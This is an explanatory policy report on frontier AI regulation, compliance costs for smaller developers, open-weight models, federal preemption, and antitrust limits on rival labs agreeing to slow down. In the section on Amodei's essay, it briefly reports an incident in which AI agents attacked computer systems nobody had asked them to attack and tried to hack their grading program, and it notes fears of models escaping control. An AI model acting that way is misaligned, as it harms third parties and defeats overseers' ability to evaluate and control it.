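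Unlike most work of this kind, the study also counts injuries and deaths. Rogers found no significant increase in serious injuries or deaths. Some rates rose after devices moved to the middle regulatory class, but the increases were too small to distinguish from chance, so the study does not rule out a real increase. Rates fell after devices moved to the lowest class, probably because FDA clearance had protected manufacturers from many lawsuits and losing that protection forced them to take more care. Safety improved most at larger companies, because a small company can escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. A revised version, Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, keeps these conclusions but limits the fall in severe incidents to mature technologies and places where manufacturers are easier to sue.

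### Airlines

From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. An airline needed a "trunk certificate" to fly the major interstate routes. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, the CAB had never given one to a new domestic airline by the late 1970s, although 79 had applied since 1950 and the market had grown to more than 240 times its 1938 size. Eighty-six new airlines started up in that period, but they were limited to smaller routes.

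Passengers paid higher fares as a result. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that fares were as much as 50% to 100% higher than they would have been without the CAB. Economists of the time could make such estimates because airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the CAB's control and charged much less for flights of similar length.

Congress began removing controls on airlines in 1978, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the end of 1984. Newcomers such as People Express started flying, and Southwest expanded beyond Texas. Many newcomers failed or sold out within ten years, and a wave of mergers followed, so few new national airlines lasted. Travellers still gained. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston's *The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation* (1986) compared 1977 fares and schedules with those that deregulated airlines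 would have offered that year, and estimated the gain to travellers at about $6 billion a year in 1977 dollars.

Opponents of AI regulation like to cite this example. *Against AI regulatory capture* (Erick Erickson, The Alpena News, 2026) opens with the CAB's record and argues that a federal approval process would protect Anthropic from competition in the same way. But the CAB limited entry by asking whether the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue that it did not. These limits were separate from its safety rules, which it wrote until 1958, when Congress gave that job to what is now the Federal Aviation Administration. The FAA kept its powers after 1978 and still had to certify every new airline. The example is strong evidence against letting officials decide how many companies a market needs, but much weaker evidence against safety tests, since the wave of new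 airlines arrived with the safety rules still in force.

### Exemptions for small firms

Exemptions meant to protect small companies can also discourage them from growing. In France, a company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and follow stricter procedures for mass layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) found that between 1995 and 2007, more than twice as many French firms had 49 employees as had 50. Natural growth would not produce such a sharp drop, so many firms must have stayed below 50 on purpose.

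It is less certain how much this hurts the economy. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules cost firms with 50 or more employees as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They estimate the national loss at 3.4% of income if wages adjust slowly and 1.3% if they adjust freely. François Gourio and Nicolas Roys, in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (2014), modelled the rules mainly as a one-off cost of reaching 50 employees, equal to about a year of an average salary. They found that removing the rules would raise output per worker by less than 0.3%. The clustering of firms at 49 employees is therefore consistent with either a serious loss or a trivial one. Neither team measured what workers gained from the councils and committees.

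### Regulation across the whole economy

Case studies tend to examine rules already suspected of doing harm. The RegData database allows a broader test by counting words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and estimating which industries those regulations apply to each year.

*Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, by Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, used a database of federal rules by industry and found that small firms cope worse than large ones when their industry's rules multiply. The Mercatus Center, a research institute that favours lighter regulation, published the work. In *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2018), Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok used the same database to test whether regulation explained why Americans had been starting fewer businesses for about thirty years. If regulation were the main cause, the decline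 should have been steepest in the industries where rules grew fastest. It was not, and they concluded that federal regulation could not explain the trend. Tabarrok is a long-standing critic of the FDA, so he is unlikely to have wanted this result.

The two findings are compatible, because rules can be hard on small firms without being the reason Americans start fewer of them. Counting words is also a crude way to measure regulation. The 1962 drug law would add few "musts" to the total despite the harm it did to small drug companies. Goldschlag and Tabarrok's result is therefore evidence against the broad claim that regulation in general entrenches incumbents, but it doesn't show what any particular rule does.

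### Which features carry over to frontier AI

The cost of entry is the biggest difference between these industries and frontier AI. Google charges app developers a one-time fee of $25 to join its store, so even a modest legal bill could decide whether an app is released. The same bill would be negligible for a company that can pay to train a frontier model. Apps are like the small market in the entry model, so the GDPR studies are a poor guide to whether OpenAI will face new rivals. They are more relevant to the small companies that build products on other people's models, if a rule applied to them.

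Customers would probably behave similarly under AI regulation. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept the biggest vendors because they offered a better product or lower legal risk. Businesses that might be liable for the AI models they use also have reason to reduce their legal risk by choosing a well-known supplier, especially if a rule is so vague that nobody can be sure who complies.

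Drug approval is the closest precedent for licensing and the most worrying one for small developers, but it is weak evidence about a law that only requires disclosure. The FDA also gave small companies no exemption. If the 1962 law had covered only the largest manufacturers, the companies that Thomas found suffered most would have been exempt until they grew. They would then have faced the same problem as French firms at the size threshold. But thousands of firms pass through that size in France, whereas very few AI companies are near the frontier.

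The device study supports relaxing rules once regulators have evidence, but not skipping review at the start. Rogers studied established kinds of device, and the FDA puts markedly new ones in the strictest class by default until it knows how they behave. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, so no regulator has a long injury record to go by. Lawsuits could replace approval in Rogers's cases because the manufacturers could usually pay damages. A large enough AI disaster could bankrupt even a leading developer, so the threat of lawsuits would give it less incentive to be careful, as happened with the small device makers.

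The potential harm is also different. A bad drug or device mainly injures the patients who use it, while a cyberattack or an engineered disease would injure people who had never used the model. None of these studies measures the value of preventing that kind of harm. They provide evidence about compliance costs and lost competition, but apart from Rogers's counts of injuries, they provide little about the benefits of regulation.

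## How do AI laws and proposals treat smaller developers?

Unlike the American drug law of 1962, which applied to small and large companies alike, the state laws on frontier AI apply only to developers whose models pass a threshold of training computation. They impose their heaviest duties only on the developers with the most revenue. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model normally has no duties under these laws.

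The threshold in the state laws is 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform while training a model. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour would need about 69 million hours to reach that threshold, which would cost roughly $140 million. Reaching 10²⁵, the threshold in some proposals, would cost $14 million. These figures are illustrative, and newer chips do the work more cheaply, but a developer that can afford 10²⁶ operations is small only compared with companies like OpenAI or Google.

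### Coverage and duties

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a lighter law, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois became the third state with a frontier law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

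The table compares these with three American proposals. Two come from Anthropic: the testing plan it published with Amodei's essay in June 2026 and the draft bill that *Politico* published in October. The third is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July. It was the main frontier AI bill before Congress when Anthropic's draft leaked.

| Measure | Training computation | Size test for the heavier duties | Duties below the size test | Added duties above it |
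|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100m | None | Not applicable | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly audit, incident reports |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500m yearly revenue | Report on each new model, incident reports | Published safety framework, risk assessments |
| RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500m yearly revenue | Much as in California | Much as in California |
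| SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500m yearly revenue | Much as in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Any general-purpose model; heavier duties over 10²⁵ | None | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data | Risk testing and mitigation, incident reports, security |
| Anthropic's plan, June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500m yearly AI revenue, or over $1bn yearly AI research spending | None | Risk tests, public reports, outside evaluation, security, incident reports |
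| Draft bill, October 2026 | Over 10²⁵ | $500m revenue | A separate lower tier | Safety plans, incident reports, outside evaluation every 180 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Over 10²⁶ | Over three years, more than $50m revenue and at least $1bn AI spending; a top tier at $5bn and $10bn | Report on each new model, incident reports | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration; in the top tier, continuing outside assessment |

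The three state laws differ mainly over audits. Only Illinois requires them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Smaller developers also face little risk of private lawsuits under these laws. Illinois and New York expressly rule them out, and in California only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, though employees can sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini.

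The EU's law covers much smaller developers. It has no revenue test, and the European Commission's guidelines treat about 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. At the prices above, that much computing costs about $140,000, which a university spin-off could easily afford. The duties at that level are mostly paperwork, much of which goes to regulators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with California's law, which requires developers to publish their reports.

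### Does SB 53 exempt smaller companies?

In an August 2026 reply to the investor Gavin Baker on X, Amodei wrote that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt any company below a certain amount of revenue" or training cost. Amodei put the cut-off in SB 53 at $500 million.

SB 53 places some duties on every developer of a frontier model and uses a $500 million revenue test to decide which developers owe heavier ones. ZwillGen and Davis Wright Tremaine both explain that every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report when it releases a new model. The report must give the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, and the law protects their employees who report certain dangers.

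These duties are light, however. Most developers already publish this kind of information in a system card, the document that describes a new model. Illinois lets a developer use its system card to meet the equivalent duty, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California's SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for developers above the revenue line. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations therefore has duties under SB 53 but faces no civil fine under the law for neglecting them.

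Amodei's claim is right about nearly all AI companies, because their models stay below the computation threshold. The claim also fits SB 1047 better, because that bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes it as a bill for large developers only. But SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a start-up with no sales that spent $110 million on one training run would have had the same duties as Google.

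SB 53's exemption for smaller developers widened as the bill moved through the California legislature. A State Assembly committee first added a revenue test of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Later amendments raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, excluded models below the bill's computation threshold, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. According to an Assembly analysis, these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

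Amodei also wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leaders and give smaller competitors an advantage. SB 53 gives smaller competitors only a weak advantage, because its costs are mostly fixed and so leave the leaders' prices and sales unchanged. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it made a different argument, that without a common duty to disclose, a leading laboratory might cut back its safety work to keep up with other leaders that did less.

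### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and on 23 July 2026 the House referred it to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The duties in the bill's lowest tier resemble California's. A frontier developer of any size must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

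The penalties are much harsher than California's. Any frontier developer, however small, that breaks these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. A month's delay in filing one report could cost $30 million. Judges may well impose far less on a small company, but the bill does not require them to.

The Commerce Secretary could also order a developer in any tier to suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order could last 45 days, and the developer could challenge it in court during that time only on constitutional grounds. The developer could also ask the department for a hearing, and the department would have 30 days to decide. A start-up with one model and costs of $5 million a month would spend $7.5 million during a 45-day suspension.

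Under the FRONTIER Act, a company must pass both a revenue test and a spending test to enter the middle tier. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion but earned only $40 million over three years would stay in the lowest tier. Anthropic's June plan requires only one or the other, so it would cover that laboratory if at least one year's research spending passed $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act would burden well-funded newcomers less, and these are the companies most likely to challenge the leaders. It would also let them train models as powerful as the leaders' without an outside audit.

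Middle-tier companies must register, pay a fee and, if they are privately held, name each owner of 5% or more of their shares. The bill gives the department no power to reject a registration, so this is not licensing. Top-tier companies must hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safety measures are adequate and to report at least every six months.

Companies might try to stay below each threshold, just as French rules kept firms at 49 employees, but the effect should be weaker here. A company that has already spent $950 million on AI is unlikely to stop there to avoid an audit. Companies that enter a new tier also have at least 90 days to comply. Officials may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they cannot extend the heavier duties to small companies without a new law.

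The bill's definition of training computation could still surprise a small company, because it counts a model's original training together with any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts the model to a particular task). Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars. The resulting model's total is above 10²⁶ operations, although the start-up performed almost none of them. The natural reading is that a frontier developer must have used the computation itself, but the text could be clearer about this, given the size of the penalties.

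*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December Trahan had revised the bill and two other bills had joined it. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of any advanced model, which is licensing. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Small developers have most reason to fear approval and liability rules, so the coverage thresholds in these bills matter more than those in a disclosure law.

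### Anthropic's two proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei models the June plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. A government agency or government-authorised private organisations could do the testing. Anthropic's detailed version would also require a company to have a security programme, report incidents within 15 days, and state each year that it has followed its own safety framework. An outside evaluator would publish a review of the company's risk report.

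Developers below the plan's size test would have no obligations, so this plan does give the complete exemption that Amodei ascribed to SB 53. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies the plan would cover. The plan suggests that, as dangerous models become cheaper to train, legislators might switch from a computation threshold to one based on what a model can do. A small company with an unusually capable model could then lose its exemption, unless legislators kept the size test.

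The October draft would cover smaller developers in a way the June plan would not. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes two tiers and says that anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a frontier developer. That threshold is a tenth of California's. The draft was unfinished, with penalty amounts left blank or in brackets.

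Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could initially suspend the model for 45 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue the order directly.

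An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals. The June plan did list enforcement through the courts as one option. But it would also have let an agency act on a "significant risk" of catastrophe, a lower bar than imminent risk, and it counted automated AI research as a fourth danger. The draft's narrower power would protect all developers from arbitrary orders, but it would matter most to small ones, which are least able to withstand a suspension.

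### What compliance costs

The best-known published estimates of compliance costs concern the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, not its rules for general-purpose models. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that the required quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, warned that a small company could therefore have to pay up to €400,000. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which had worked on the Commission's study, replied that the figure applied only to companies that did not already have such a system.

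Even the full €400,000 is only about 0.3% of the $140 million it might cost to train a model at 10²⁶ operations. The lighter duties in SB 53 may cost about as much. If a small frontier developer needed two full-time employees, at $400,000 each, to write its reports and handle incidents, it would spend $800,000 a year, or 0.6% of the cost of that training run.

The FRONTIER Act's spending tests also limit how heavy the burden can be. A company enters the middle tier only after spending at least $1 billion on AI in three years, an average of $333 million a year. If the framework and audit cost $10 million a year, they would add 3% to that. A top-tier company has spent at least $3.3 billion a year on average, so even $50 million in compliance costs would add only 1.5%. The same $50 million would be 15% of yearly spending for a company that had just entered the middle tier, so it matters that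 the bill requires continuing outside assessment only for the top tier.

In the Harvard analysis that Fortune cited, tripled compliance costs wipe out the profit of a start-up with a 13% profit margin and a modest legal budget. Such a company is unlikely to have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so it probably isn't the kind of developer that frontier laws target. Its compliance costs come mostly from laws on privacy, consumer protection and particular uses of AI, which apply whether or not a frontier law exists.

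Cost per company is also a poor measure of how much safety the money buys. In a footnote to the June essay, Amodei warns that with a fixed list of requirements, those that matter very little can easily consume 95% of the effort. He was describing Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, and the 95% is an impression, not a measurement. If it is roughly right, a badly chosen list would waste money at every company, and small companies have less money to spare.

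### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes its weights can still meet most of the reporting duties, since it can describe the model before release as easily as any other company. The July FRONTIER Act would require a new report for the release because it treats publishing weights as a substantial modification of the model. The bill's security rule covers only "nonpublic" weights, so a developer would not have to protect weights it had already published.

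Open-weight developers could report incidents, but their reports would reveal less. The 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred. A company that runs its own model can watch for signs of misuse, but an open-weight developer may first hear of an attack from the news. The government would then learn of the incident late, even if the developer complied with the law.

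An open-weight developer could not fully carry out an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, because it could stop offering downloads but could not delete other people's copies. The order would also cover modified versions and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, later models trained largely on the original's output. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. A start-up that had downloaded the weights and modified them independently would probably not be bound, but one with a support contract from the developer might be, and violations could cost $10 million a day. A small company whose lawyers could not rule out that risk might choose a closed model instead.

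Better drafting can remove part of this problem. SB 1047 limited its shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, so that a developer would not break the law by failing to shut down copies it did not control. Fixing flaws found after release is harder to deal with. If an evaluator finds a weakness six months after release, a company that hosts its model can fix it for everyone, while an open-weight developer can fix it only in the next version.

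The EU's law is the only one in the table with an exemption specifically for open models. Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models that present a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The American state laws and the FRONTIER Act leave out most open-weight models only because those models used too little computation to be covered.

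Supporters of special treatment for open-weight models argue that these laws' requirement to give evaluators access adds little, because anyone can already examine such models without the developer's permission. They also point to the small companies that rely on them. Amodei accepts that open weights spread power to some extent, but argues that they mostly shift it to whoever has the most chips.

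The case against special treatment for open-weight models is that their release can't be undone, which is also what makes compliance hard. Testing before release is therefore the last chance to catch a dangerous ability before it is permanently available, and an exemption would remove that test. Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier, and wrote in August that the Trump administration was reportedly planning to do this.

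The two arguments concern different duties, so a law can accommodate both. It can exempt open-weight developers from paperwork that openness makes redundant, and from recalls they cannot carry out, with little loss of safety. An exemption from testing before release is much harder to defend for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because publishing the weights makes outside scrutiny easier only once anyone can download them. Competition would still suffer if a model failed the test. Its developer could perhaps still sell access to it with safeguards, but the small companies that had hoped to download it would be unable to.

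### Federal law and the states

Congress can override state laws with a federal one, which is called preemption. Supporters often present preemption as relief for small companies, which would otherwise have to follow different rules in every state. How much relief they would get depends on which state laws Congress overrides.

The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties for AI developers on disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targeted laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The clause would have protected developers of every size, including those too small to have any duties under the Act itself.

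The bill would have saved most small companies almost nothing at first, since the state laws it would have preempted don't apply to them. It left in place state laws on consumer protection, privacy, civil rights and children's safety, which do apply to small companies that build on other people's models. The few small frontier developers would have exchanged three similar state laws for one federal law with much larger penalties than California's. The main benefit would be protection from future state laws. Without preemption, any state could set a lower threshold that covers hundreds of start-ups, and each would have to follow fifty legislatures to know whether it was covered.

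An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have treated small developers more leniently. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft set a revenue threshold even for its basic category of "frontier developers", while the state laws set none for that category. DLA Piper judged in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could preempt several state laws on developers, including all three frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

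In June Anthropic opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as the toughest measures in Anthropic's own plan. It also wanted any preemption to cover only subjects the federal law regulated. The October draft would have ended state rules on safety disclosure, incident reports and evaluation, but its power to block models was weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic conceded the preemption wording was "not precise enough".

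None of the three bills under discussion in December would preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. States could keep adding their own duties, and a small developer's exemption would last only as long as every state with a frontier law kept its threshold high.

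## Should rival AI companies be allowed to agree on safety limits?

Laws and bills on frontier AI could harm competition through compliance costs. An agreement among rival companies to slow down harms competition directly, because customers lose the improvements that the race would have brought, and the companies may even save money. But a company that slows down alone may only lose its lead to a less careful rival, so some people who fear the race want the leading companies to be allowed to agree to slow down.

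### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to keep training models, but to take enough time to make each one safe and to have outsiders confirm it.

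Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An extra year or two would let researchers learn from today's models how to make later ones safer. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers.

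The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

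The legal trouble is mostly with the agreement among companies, because a company can admit evaluators without consulting its rivals and antitrust law does not govern diplomacy. Amodei conceded that some forms of agreement were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the essay called for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

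Altman replied within hours that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). The head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, also agreed that weekend, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already disagreed (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to join what Hoffman called an "AI OPEC" (2026, *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*). OPEC is the group of oil-exporting countries that limits production to keep prices up. Hoffman doubted that an AI version would ever form, because technology executives are too competitive.

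### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that decides alone to delay its model does not violate Section 1, because it has made no agreement. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. A promise among rivals to hold back their next models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

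An agreement between rivals may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But to find out, a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

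Joint safety standards are usually lawful. Courts normally apply the rule of reason to them, because a common standard can help customers compare products. But like a standard set by law, it can also shut out a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. AI companies would therefore run fairly little legal risk by agreeing on a common test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but the risk would be greater if they chose a test they knew only their own models could pass.

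Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. Felstead shows that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. The table compares versions of that scheme with looser kinds of cooperation.

| Arrangement | What a company gives up | Antitrust risk |
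|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Nothing | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies warn each other of threats | Nothing, if they keep release plans out of it | Usually low |
| Companies write common safety tests | Some freedom in how it tests | Usually modest, under the rule of reason |
| Each company has a contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Freedom to carry on after a rival's model fails | Serious, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
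| Companies agree to pause together | Freedom to develop and release | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| A law orders all of them to pause | The same freedom, by legal order | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A joint pause would be more likely to hold if companies had to notify rivals, allow inspections and face penalties for cheating, but these terms would also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A vague understanding carries less legal risk but is less likely to slow anyone down. The Future of Life Institute, a group that works on catastrophic risks, called for a voluntary pause in a 2023 open letter, and no laboratory paused.

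### Warnings about threats and the Banks–Schiff bill

*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for AI laboratories that share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that at one stage that year senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill.

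An antitrust exemption for sharing threat information is much easier to justify than one for agreeing on pace. If OpenAI discovers a trick that makes chatbots explain how to grow a dangerous virus and warns Google, Google can still decide how to fix its own model and when to release the next one. Customers lose nothing and get a safer product. If the two companies instead agree that neither will release a new model before March, customers who would have had one in January lose two months of use. A bill limited to threat information would not make the second agreement legal.

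The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, is a model for such a bill. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers some research that AI laboratories might share, but would prefer Congress to say so. Safety information can be hard to separate from commercial information in practice. For example, a warning that "our March model failed its virus test" contains a release date as well as a threat. An exemption could require companies to leave out dates and commercial plans.

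It is hard to tell how much cooperation current law prevents. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared antitrust regulators. They may equally have wanted to keep their unreleased models secret from a competitor, and an antitrust exemption would not change that.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They use AI in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and so made subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages for everyone affected, an injunction and a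 jury trial. No ruling had been reported by early December.

The evidence is almost all public. Stan reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei's essay is the alleged offer, and the replies to it are the alleged acceptance. The plaintiffs also emphasize the waiver, arguing that the companies knew they needed permission and went ahead without it. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

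Some of this evidence is weak. Musk's three words commit SpaceXAI to nothing, and Altman's clearest promise was to admit evaluators, which limits nobody's output. A company may have requested a waiver only to make sure its actions would be lawful. Lehane's statement is more damaging because it describes work that had already begun. The companies probably broke no law if they were designing tests together, but they may have if they were discussing how fast to release models. If the case survives long enough, a court could order them to hand over documents that would settle this. The plaintiffs would also have to show that customers lost something, which means estimating how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement.

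The complaint does not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. It has little need to, since the engineers lost their case despite sincere concern for safety. The plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Antitrust law generally protects rivals who lobby together for a rule, even one that would hurt their competitors. So the four companies can jointly ask the government to slow them all down, although they may not be able to make a private agreement to slow down.

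### Exemption, guidance or neither

Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Either the request had grown or reporters had come to describe it more broadly. By calling it "moat-digging", the administration accused the companies of trying to keep competitors out. Trump had at first made a different objection, that slowing down would give China an advantage, and by 14 September he was calling the whole idea a "sick conspiracy".

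"Moat-digging" is a slightly odd charge against a slowdown, because leaders who only slow themselves down don't keep newcomers out. The phrase would fit an exemption with further terms, for instance if the members shared safety techniques only with each other, or if customers came to treat membership as a sign of safety that outsiders could not get. A plain agreement to slow down is better described as a cartel, since its members would stop competing on how fast they improve.

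Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They would instead give the companies' safety talks a definite structure until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Under existing law, the companies could discuss tests and threats with fairly little legal risk, but they could not safely agree on how fast to develop AI. Their proposal therefore leaves the main purpose of Amodei's second step to a future government.

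Most antitrust specialists on a panel that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed an exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one who warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety". For example, in 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust fumes to delay pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. An AI agreement could slow safety work in the same way if the members shared their safety research and then felt no pressure to do more of it than their rivals.

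Members of the panel disagreed about what should replace the exemption. Some thought existing law was already enough to distinguish honest cooperation from a cartel, and one of them preferred to regulate AI directly because the big developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. The most common view was that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should publish guidance. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. In its reply, the Mercatus Center argued that cooperation among AI firms can help competition. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" giving the department's view of the plan.

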